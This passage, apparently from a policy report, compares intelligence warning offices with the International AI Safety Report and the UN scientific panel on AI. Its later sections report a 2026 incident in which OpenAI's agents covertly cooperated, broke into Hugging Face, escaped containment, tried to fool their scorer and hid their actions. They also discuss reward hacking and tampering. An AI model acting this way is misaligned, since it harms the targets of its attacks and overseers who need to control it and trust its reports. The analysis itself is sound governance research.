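A week was probably enough for some response. Mitzel notes that in 1961, when Iraq also threatened Kuwait, Britain sent troops there before any invasion. Iraq did not invade, so Mitzel counts the warning as correct, but Iraq would also not have invaded if it had never meant to. Officials who wanted to copy Britain in 1990 would have had to accept that they might never learn whether they had been right.

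Mitzel goes further, arguing that Hussein's speeches alone should have made the invasion look almost certain by 17 July. This argument relies too much on hindsight. In April Hussein had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and an analyst who took all his threats as plans might have expected a different war. Allen himself did not base his judgement on the speeches.

One correct warning is also weak evidence of how often the warning officer was right. Judging the post fairly would require a list of everything its holders warned about, including the dangers that never materialized. Without that list, the Kuwait case shows that a warning specialist can see something the regional experts miss, but not that specialists usually do.

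### The argument for a separate office

Grabo's main argument is that the most accurate warnings usually come from a patient review of weeks or months of evidence, and the analysts who cover a country have no time for this during a crisis. They have to read a flood of new reports while also writing summaries and attending meetings. Grabo therefore wanted some analysts whose only job was to examine indications in depth.

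Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve this problem, because evidence often doesn't become clearer as an attack approaches. *Strategic Warning*, Grabo's article for the CIA, describes the belief that it does as common. An army may finish its most visible preparations well before it attacks, and then bad weather or political hesitation may delay it. The period just before the attack can then look calm, which makes an early warning look like a mistake.

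People who have already published a view are also slow to change it. Grabo calls this "pride of previous position" and adds that junior analysts who disagree with recognised experts face strong pressure to conform, even when their managers officially welcome dissent. A separate staff has no earlier forecast to defend, at least when it is new.

Grabo claims that in probably every warning failure someone was right and didn't get a proper hearing, and that more often than not the minority was right. James Williams, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, writes in the foreword to Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that accurate and timely warnings have mostly come from a minority. If true, this would be a strong reason not to make warnings wait for consensus.

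But much of the claim follows from how Grabo chose the cases. When the majority correctly expects an attack, there is usually no warning failure to study, so the cases are mostly ones in which the majority was wrong and anybody who was right was in the minority. A warning office needs to know how often a minority that predicts disaster turns out to be right across all cases, including the many quiet weeks when it was wrong, and Grabo doesn't supply that figure. The claim supports giving dissenters a hearing, which takes little effort, more strongly than it supports acting on what they say.

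Gentry and Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, want a more independent office than the one Grabo described. Both men worked in US intelligence and later taught warning to its analysts. *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz's review of their book, summarises the proposal as a small unit of senior analysts who may bypass the normal process of clearing their work with other agencies. Gentry and Gordon think ordinary analysts can't do warning work and their managers won't support it. Their unit would be close to what this report calls a single owner. The Watch Committee's bland reports suggest that the right to bypass clearance matters more than having a separate office.

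### The objections

Manosevitz, an intelligence officer, complains that Gentry and Gordon don't deal with the obvious dangers of such a unit. Its members could fall into groupthink, notice only evidence that confirms their fears, or pick out the reports that suit their case. Other agencies' reviewers exist partly to catch these mistakes. He also criticises them for quickly dismissing prediction markets, since nobody can improve a forecaster's accuracy without tracking the forecasts. A unit that bypasses review especially needs such a record, because it may be the only check on the unit.

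Team B, set up in the United States in 1976, shows how a separate team can go wrong. Outside advisers to the president thought the agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union, so the government appointed three groups of outsiders to challenge the official analysts. Two groups worked on narrow technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence, and cooperated well. The third, under the historian Richard Pipes, took on the broad question of Soviet objectives. Marchio describes its report as a long polemic that aimed to discredit the official team, and someone soon leaked it to the press. Evidence could settle the technical groups' questions, which probably made it easier to disagree politely. An AI warning team might do better assessing what a particular model can do than how dangerous AI is in general.

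A more basic objection is that a separate warning office may lack expertise. In June 1976 a senior CIA manager argued that the Strategic Warning Staff was not equipped to warn of war, and that the job belonged to the entire intelligence community. Three colleagues replied that the staff supplemented the ordinary offices' work by taking a second look, and that it could concentrate on warning signs because it did not have to write daily reports. The Kuwait case supports them to some extent, since Allen did not need to know more about Arab politics than the regional experts to see that the Iraqi force was too large for the operation they expected.

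That reply works best where the warning signs are easy to read. Grabo points out that an obscure specialist may be the first to notice something abnormal in information that current analysts might find meaningless. She concludes that it is a mistake to leave warning to a few specialists. In AI, the person who recognises an odd result may be an engineer who knows how a particular evaluation works, as when an internal team at OpenAI noticed its agents' messages in May 2026. A warning office would depend on such people to report what they notice.

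Critics also thought that warning offices duplicated other people's work. When Colby's staff presented the new system in 1975, L. Dean Brown of the State Department asked how Alert Memoranda would differ from the daily briefings officials already received. A colleague answered that a daily bulletin might cover 15 or 20 situations, while a memorandum covered the one the director thought officials should concentrate on. Some repetition was intended, because a busy official could easily miss an important item. A 1972 study had counted 316 current intelligence publications, although most had a narrow readership.

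The hardest objection to answer is that separate offices are easy to ignore. Grabo describes a newcomer who heard that indications analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's later entry into the war. The newcomer replied that the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

Policymakers could ignore a consensus warning too. In October 1990, two months after the invasion of Kuwait, a National Intelligence Estimate predicted that Yugoslavia would soon break up. The estimate was blunt and correct, and it had the agencies' combined authority. Manosevitz notes that Gentry and Gordon use it as an example of a warning that senior policymakers ignored because it was unwelcome. Within a few months, US leaders had disregarded one accurate warning from a specialist and one from a consensus. Two cases can't show which kind of warning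 persuades more often, but they suggest that who issues a warning matters less than whether policymakers want to hear it.

### Betts on the limits of reform

The political scientist Richard Betts made the classic argument against expecting too much from reorganisation in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He concluded that the people who collect information are rarely to blame for well-known surprises, while analysts are to blame more often and decision-makers most often. A new office can improve analysis without changing what a president or minister is prepared to believe.

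Betts also argued that a reform aimed at one kind of error tends to produce another. If analysts warn more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and readers who have seen many false alarms respond less to new warnings. If analysts always report the worst case, officials will either spend far too much or stop listening. Giving leaders several competing assessments protects minority views, but it also lets them choose whichever one suits an existing policy. An official devil's advocate may be useful at first, but colleagues may later treat the objections as a formality.

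Signal detection theory describes the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, but Betts adds that the audience changes in response. His argument is weakest when a reform gives analysts better evidence. For example, requiring AI labs to report near misses could reduce missed threats without causing more false alarms.

Betts was also writing mainly about war, where a temporary precaution with few drawbacks is rarely available. For Israel, calling up the reserves was very expensive and disruptive, and it might have provoked the enemy.

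Grabo rejected the idea that failures are inevitable. She found that in cases where a warning could have made a difference, analysts had nearly always ignored, misread or failed to explain convincingly some significant indications. But those indications are easier to pick out once everyone knows which ones mattered. Grabo and Betts differ less than they seem to, since Betts also thought modest improvements were possible and Grabo expected some errors to continue.

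### What a separate owner could have changed

Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 attack by Egypt and Syria is the clearest case for a second source of warning. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Its senior officers used this theory to explain away the armies gathering on both borders. In the first days of October, a lieutenant in Southern Command, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them to headquarters.

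The Agranat Commission, which Israel set up after the war, blamed the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, among others. It also objected that the government relied on a single organisation for its assessments, and recommended research units in the foreign ministry and in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. An independent official responsible for warning, who could read Siman-Tov's papers and speak directly to the prime minister, might well have helped, because the evidence existed but one organisation controlled its interpretation. Even an extra day or two to mobilise would have been valuable.

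Anyone responsible for warning would still have had to overcome the effect of a false alarm that spring. In May 1973 Israel raised its readiness for an attack that did not come, although Zeira had advised that war was unlikely. This made him look reliable and the people who had worried look nervous.

Israel later gave military intelligence a devil's advocate office. The CIA's journal reprinted an article about the office in 1985, and US reformers studied it. Yet half a century of official devil's advocacy did not prevent the surprise Hamas attack of October 2023, which Marchio lists among apparent failures of Israeli intelligence. He concludes that agencies should encourage disagreement in all their analytical divisions rather than depend on one office or person to supply the alternatives.

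The evidence from the September 11 attacks is more mixed. The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning throughout 2001, and the broad danger was already known. On 6 August, President Bush received a briefing item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". A separate warning officer had little to add to that message, and Davis found that officials who believed the general warning still did not take measures to match it.

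CIA officers had known since early 2000 that one of the future September 11 hijackers held a US visa, but they did not put him on a watchlist until late August 2001. That July, an FBI agent in Phoenix had raised concerns about extremists at American flight schools, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested a suspicious flight student. Someone with access to both agencies' files and a duty to look for connections could perhaps have linked these facts. The existing warning officer worked for the director of central intelligence, who did not run the FBI. Giving someone that duty would not have been enough without also giving them the information, and an AI warning officer without access to information inside the labs would have a similar problem.

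The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The CIA had already created a Red Cell within days of the attacks. This small unit wrote papers to provoke thought, not to give an authoritative assessment. Readers could use its ideas without mistaking them for the agencies' agreed view. This is one way for the same organization to produce both consensus assessments and speculative warnings.

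A warning office could have helped least with the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The consensus process had produced a false alarm, and analysts who start by looking for a threat would probably have made it worse.

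Speed contributed to the failure. The agencies wrote the estimate in less than three weeks because Congress wanted it before voting on the use of force. They recorded dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not find the case for a revived nuclear programme convincing, and from the Energy Department's experts, who doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. But the public version the government released a few days later left out much of this disagreement. A short summary of a consensus assessment on AI could also omit disagreement, even if the full report records it carefully.

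In 2005 the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure called for formal groups of contrarian analysts who would be "licensed to be troublesome". Marchio notes the commission's condition that these groups not simply take a harder line than everyone else, as Team B had done. A useful contrarian in 2002 would have argued that the threat from Iraq was smaller than it looked. By that standard, a warning office needs someone whose job is to argue against its warnings.

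### The cuts of 2025

The US agencies have since reduced the central staff that did much of this joint work. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting chair and the chair's deputy at the National Intelligence Council, which oversees National Intelligence Estimates. The council had recently contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. Gabbard's office said it was removing political bias from intelligence. Critics thought she had dismissed the two officials for an unwelcome judgement. If the critics are right, the formal process for recording disagreement does little to protect analysts who disagree with the president.

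In August 2025 Gabbard announced a plan to cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by more than 40%, arguing that it had become bloated and duplicated other agencies' work. Clapper had abolished the dedicated warning office 14 years earlier, but the plan affected two groups that did related work. It eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range public forecast called *Global Trends*. It also broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated warnings about foreign election interference, and moved its core functions elsewhere.

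Gabbard's argument about duplication is the one Brown raised in 1975. It has some force, since other agencies can still watch for foreign influence or study long-term trends. But they also have daily reports to write, and Grabo wanted separate warning analysts because daily work leaves little time for the slower search for danger. In spring 2026, Marchio called for a new review of how prepared the agencies are to warn.

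## How the International AI Safety Report is drafted

The heads of the US intelligence agencies meet to approve each National Intelligence Estimate. The International AI Safety Report, the closest equivalent for frontier AI, has far more reviewers, but none of them can block its publication. Its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, is responsible for the whole text. The Report has also tried to publish more than once a year because its evidence goes out of date quickly.

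### From first draft to publication

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio led them with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. According to Bengio and colleagues, planning ran from February to July 2025. The writers used evidence published before December 2025, and the Report appeared on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

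Outside specialists read early drafts first. The writers then put together a single draft and sent it to three groups:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, to which China, India, the EU, the UN and others (more than 30 in all) sent nominees;
- senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton, known for warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of such claims;
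- companies and civil society groups. The 18 companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face.

All these reviewers could only advise. The panel gave technical feedback, and the writing team accepted comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out more detailed rules, which give the Chair the final decision on the Report's scope, writers and exact wording. When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides, and members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The government wrote these rules for the first report, but a notice on its website, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still presented them as current in July 2025, when the second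 edition was in preparation.

An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the first edition. Bengio confirmed that the US commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The Report was published anyway. If every government had needed to approve it, the US, home to most of the leading labs, could have delayed it or bargained over the text.

The Report does depend on the UK government for practical help. The UK commissioned it, owns the copyright and provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first edition. The UK has an interest in making this claim because it pays to support the project, but the rules give some reason to believe it, since they give the UK no power over the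 wording.

As Chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition, but the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views. That makes sense for a synthesis of other people's research, but someone who issues a warning has to endorse it as their own judgement.

### What government approval would add

The UK government said in 2024 that practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, had inspired the Report's principles. But the Report left out the IPCC's best-known step, in which representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

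A government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later, but contested sentences may be dropped during approval. If any one of 195 governments can block a sentence, and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the sentence has only a 14% chance of getting through. These figures are invented, and real negotiators usually reword a sentence before they drop it, but even a small chance of objection matters a lot when so many governments can object.

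A majority rule would avoid most of this problem. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the UN's AI panel, suggested that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority. Members could also amend the wording by the same majority and record their dissent. A few objectors could not then hold up the text, although a large bloc still could.

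Critics of the IPCC think pressure from governments makes it understate danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the workshop report discussed earlier, makes this case, but it is about AI, so it is second-hand evidence about the IPCC. Requiring governments to approve the text would make it understate danger only if they objected more often to alarming sentences than to reassuring ones. An oil exporter might do so, but a low-lying island state has reason to object to wording that is too mild.

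Scientists could also understate a danger without pressure from governments. A writer who expects dozens of experts to check a sentence may choose the version that is easiest to defend, and evidence of a new danger is usually weaker than evidence of an old one. The International AI Safety Report does not need government approval, but its writers still face many reviewers. If caution among experts is the main cause of understatement, the report could have the same problem as the IPCC.

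### The note on o3 and the Key Updates

The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was out of date before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. A Chair's note near the front of the report describes the results, including one on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought was out of reach.

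In the note, Bengio asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. He also acknowledged that there was no public information about how OpenAI's o3 performed in real use, and none that could confirm or rule out major new risks.

The UK published the edition on 29 January 2025, 55 days after the writing closed. Bengio's note also mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that same month, so as Chair, he could evidently change the front of the Report within weeks. Like a warning, the note appeared quickly and relied on limited evidence, but Bengio used it to call for more research and did not ask any official to respond.

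Later that year the Report began publishing shorter Key Updates. In the foreword to the first, on 15 October 2025, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 writers for this update. As with a full edition, the panel gave only technical feedback and the Chair had ultimate responsibility.

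The first update covers what had changed since January, especially the spread of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In an article published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that these models were new and their implications uncertain when the first edition came out. By October, millions of people used them daily. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year.

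The update still went out of date before publication. The text puts the best models' score on a set of real software engineering problems at over 60%, but PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) adds that the score had passed 70% since the writers finalised the text.

The second update followed 41 days later, on 25 November, and covered safeguards. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) summarises its main findings. Skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, and could compromise a model by planting as few as 250 malicious documents in its training data. The number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in 2025, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes the panel's role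 in the same words as before.

The full edition came out ten weeks after the November Key Update, and no other Key Update seems to have followed in 2026. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) page, updated on 1 June, still describes the November document as the second of two. The Hugging Face intrusion in July would have been an obvious subject for a third.

### How quickly the 2026 findings aged

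Some findings in the February 2026 edition are precise enough to date.

| Finding, published 3 February 2026 | Date of the evidence | When events overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI agents complete half of software tasks that take a person just over two hours | August 2025 | Probably before publication |
| Nobody has reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish | Up to November 2025 | 11–13 July 2026 |
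| Experts see an even chance that AI will solve 75% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | 2025 | By September 2026 |

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had reported the two-hour figure in October, dating it to August. By the Report's own estimate, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the limit would have been between three and four hours by publication. The doubling estimate comes from tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, so it may not apply exactly, but the two-hour figure was almost certainly too low by then.

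The cyberattack finding lasted longer. The nearest case known at the time came from November 2025, when a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people making the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues explained that long attacks were unreliable because agents still lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. The finding was correct when they published it but became false 158 days later, when OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face described in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

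On the day the break-in began, the newest evidence in the Report was at least 223 days old. Of those days, 65 fell between the cut-off for evidence and publication, and the other 158 came after publication, before the next Report was out. A quicker review could have saved two months at most, so publishing more often would help more than reviewing faster.

But the Report could not have warned Hugging Face on any publishing schedule, because it draws on published research, and in early July only OpenAI's staff could have known what the company's agents were doing. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both reviewed the 2026 edition, but reviewers comment on a draft and have no duty to report new incidents afterwards.

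### Do the findings err on the low side?

All three findings, and the coding score in the first Key Update, turned out to understate what AI could do. This resembles the bias that critics see in the IPCC, but rising AI performance could also explain it, since any accurate description of that performance will soon be too low, however boldly it is worded. The table also leaves out findings that have held up, such as the Report's judgement on loss of control.

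A forecast is a better test, because forecasters try to allow for future progress. The forecast in the table came from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who also gave an even chance that models would reach 55% on the same problems by 2027. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The experts were considering undergraduate-level problems, so if Todd's figure includes harder ones, the forecast was even further off than it looks.

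The delay before publication can't explain an error of that size. Neither can review by governments, since the estimate came from a survey and the writers only reported it. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. The Report therefore seems to have repeated a mistake that most experts shared, and a warning officer who relied on the same experts would have made it too. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so an officer who listened to them would have come closer, although they have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress.

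A single forecast on one mathematics benchmark doesn't show that the Report understates the danger of AI, which depends on much more than capability.

### Shorter assessments or warnings?

The Key Updates don't meet the tests for a warning described at the start of this report. Their foreword addresses policymakers, researchers and the public, so no particular official has to respond. They also describe several months of changes, most of which specialists already knew about.

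The first update's most worrying passage, for example, reported that several developers had released their latest models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In each case the company took a precaution on weak evidence of a serious harm, which is how a warning is supposed to work. But the companies had made these decisions themselves, weeks or months before the update collected them.

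Repeating known facts can be useful, as it was when the Alert Memoranda of 1975 drew US officials' attention to a particular danger. A Key Update could do the same for a busy minister. To work like an Alert Memorandum, though, it would have to focus on one danger and go to a named person. Both of the 2025 updates instead cover many subjects for a broad readership.

In June 2026, intelligence and security officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said they expected frontier AI to make hackers far more capable, and called for urgent action (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues had been more tentative in February, leaving open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The two statements could both be true, since a threat can be urgent even if defenders eventually gain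 the most. But an official who read only the February statement might reasonably have decided to wait.

The June warning came 19 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it was too general for the company to have predicted the break-in from it. At best, some organisations might have checked their defences sooner than planned because of it.

### Why the Report might be right not to warn

The best reason for the Report not to take on early warning is that governments with very different aims can all use it. The 2026 edition opens with forewords by two ministers. Kanishka Narayan of the UK hopes a shared understanding of AI will build trust and help people adopt it, while Ashwini Vaishnaw of India connects safety with fair access to computing power and data. They can support the same account of the evidence without accepting each other's priorities. Clare similarly told China Daily that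 policymakers, whatever their views on policy, should first try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation".

Neutrality probably makes reviewers more helpful as well. A lab may correct a technical mistake in a draft that recommends nothing, but it would have more reason to argue over a draft that could lead a government to delay the lab's next model. Also, if Bengio used the Report to warn of a danger that never appeared, readers might trust its chapters on cyberattacks or employment less, even though other people had written them and the evidence had not changed.

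However, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition despite the report's neutrality. It has not explained why, and it was leaving other international agreements at about the same time, so its reasons may have had nothing to do with the content. Still, a body that gives up warning in order to keep every government's support may fail to keep that support anyway.

The Report can also be specific about danger without recommending policies. It can publish a probability and let governments decide what to do, as Roulston and Smith advised weather forecasters. The 2026 edition already does this in places. For example, it describes a pilot study in which forecasters considered whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, while superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting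 in general, gave it 8%. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs less than 8% of what it would save in that event is worth taking on either estimate. Bengio and colleagues did not have to recommend such a precaution or decide which group was right.

Publishing more of these estimates would make the Report more useful to people who issue warnings, but an estimate updated once a year can't replace a warning about something that happened last week. Bengio has spoken personally when a warning of that kind was needed. On 1 July 2026, he spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI when it released its preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

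Bengio was blunter on 23 September. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and tells the Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat". The speech was explicit, had a single author, and addressed an audience with the authority to act, so it meets most of the tests that the Key Updates fail.

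Because Bengio was speaking personally, he could warn without asking 30 governments to share his judgement. But listeners may not distinguish between Bengio speaking for himself and Bengio speaking as Chair. Some may give one scientist's opinion the weight of a report by 100 experts. Others who think the speech was alarmist may start to doubt the Report, even though its disclaimer separates it from the Chair's own views.

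## A fast brief from a consensus body

Two days before Bengio addressed the Security Council, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief giving its own account of the Hugging Face incident. Unlike the speech, the brief was issued in the name of all 40 members. The UN's *FAQ* about the panel calls it a "global early-warning system and evidence engine", so the UN expects one consensus body both to give early warnings and to assess evidence, and the brief was the first test of whether it can.

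### What the panel may do

The UN General Assembly set out the panel's powers in a four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members synthesise and analyse existing research. They present an annual report to governments at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and decide for themselves when a thematic brief is necessary. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

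Parts of this mandate fit badly with early warning. A panel that works from existing research usually has to wait for someone else to publish, and the resolution gives it no right to see a lab's confidential data. The panel also can't cover military AI, so if an army lost control of an AI agent, the panel would probably have to leave the incident to others.

Nobody on the panel has a duty to warn. The resolution has the panel as a whole decide whether to issue a brief, and doesn't authorise the co-chairs to issue one alone.

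### How 40 people agree

The resolution has no voting rule, no definition of consensus and no procedure for dissent. An earlier proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, included dissenting footnotes and a two-thirds vote, but the General Assembly adopted neither. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves, whereas at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a meeting of all member states sets them.

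The co-chairs described their working methods to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Seven working groups drafted the July report, and the whole panel met weekly. A smaller "agile" group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent editorial decisions. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a passage, and that this dissent "stays visible".

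Disagreement within the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not very visible to readers. In its July report, the panel claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. A week after the report's release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority positions. Ressa may have meant that members can see one another's objections while drafting. The International AI Safety Report has been more open about disagreement in at least one case. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative published a short dissent to the 2024 interim edition, calling its tone excessively negative.

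Ressa told governments that when 40 scientists must agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa said governments should therefore read the July report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is better evidence that consensus softens a warning than the comparisons critics draw with the IPCC, because it comes from someone who ran the process. But Ressa gave no examples of what members had left out, so outsiders can't tell how far the report understates their concern.

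The July report came out ten days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Members wrote that science could not guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating. This warning was correct and timely, but it appeared in an executive summary that also covered farming, languages, jobs and child safety, and it gave officials no reason to act that week.

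### What the brief concluded

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Its main conclusion is that greater capability can help misaligned agents (those whose goals conflict with what people intend) find loopholes and hide what they do. The panel traces such goals partly to training. A model rewarded for a measured result may learn to exploit the measure (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

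In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. It considers the training problem more serious, because a safeguard that works today may fail once agents understand it and can plan around it.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, on the grounds that no reliable estimate exists. That is probably true, but an official needs at least a rough probability to apply the cost-loss rule. The panel could still have published the range of its members' own estimates, much as the International AI Safety Report set two groups of forecasters side by side. It made no recommendations but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

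The two bodies also define loss of control differently. The panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In February, Bengio and colleagues had used a stricter definition, which required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Someone could argue that the agents' quick return to the internet in July met the panel's definition, though it clearly did not meet the February one. An official who read both documents, each produced under Bengio, might reasonably wonder how close the danger was.

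The most urgent language came from individual members. Bengio said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Qinghua Lu, another member, said that existing safeguards needed to be adapted and new ones developed. The UN's news service then ran a story that appears on Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Anyone who saw only the headline would think the panel had made a recommendation, which it had avoided doing in the brief.

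The panel did not say in the press release or on the brief's web page how members approved the text or whether any objected. It did say that its findings do not need UN approval. Oweke writes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That is a reasonable tradeoff for speed if readers know about it, but they can learn only part of this from the label "advance unedited version".

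The panel promised to post updated versions on the same page and keep the earlier ones available. It had posted no updates by 30 September, and on 6 October Tucker, Dignum and Ericson were still linking to the first version. Numbered versions are a good idea for a document produced quickly, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both had to correct their early accounts of the incident.

### The criticism

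Besides questioning the choice of incident, Tucker and colleagues asked in October why the panel treated AI agents as a special problem. In July the panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including child safety, the environment and whether existing governance works. The list was open-ended but did not include loss of control. A body meant to give early warning should be willing to change its plans after an event like this one, but the panel could have published its reasons with little downside.

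Their second objection is that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also dislike the panel's language. The panel says that words such as "cheat" and "goal" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also compares the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning in people and describes agents as willingly taking a risk for the good of the group.

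The complaint about language is fair, but the wider objection is weaker. The panel's note on wording also attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and access. A system that pursues a fixed goal through harmful shortcuts is close to what many researchers mean by a misaligned system. The facts support both readings, since OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue in June and METR found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer.

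The choice between the readings still matters because it determines who should act. If the main problem was poor oversight, courts and regulators can start with existing law. If it was the way labs train agents, nobody yet has a dependable fix. Tucker and colleagues prefer liability. The panel also discusses liability, but notes that it is hard to prove what caused a harm or to define reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one company to pay. A warning has to suggest some response, so even when 40 experts agree on the facts, their warning can still be contested.

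The critics' last complaint, which they had explained more fully in July, is that the panel is opaque. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it gives no amounts or conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and afterwards, but the panel had not published the declarations. The critics stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the complaint does not come from an opponent of the whole idea.

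Pressure on this point grew after the brief, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at big US technology firms. It is unclear how such ties would influence a brief. A company might welcome an account that blames training methods the whole industry uses, but not a claim that its own safeguards are unravelling. Published declarations of interest would let readers judge for themselves, and a panel that wants people to act on thin evidence needs their trust more than one that writes only annual reports.

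The panel does not seem to have replied publicly to the October article.

### Whether it came in time

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the brief 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. The technical reports by OpenAI and METR were available for only the last 26 of those days, so the panel worked very quickly for a group of 40. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, so the brief made its findings public about eight months sooner.

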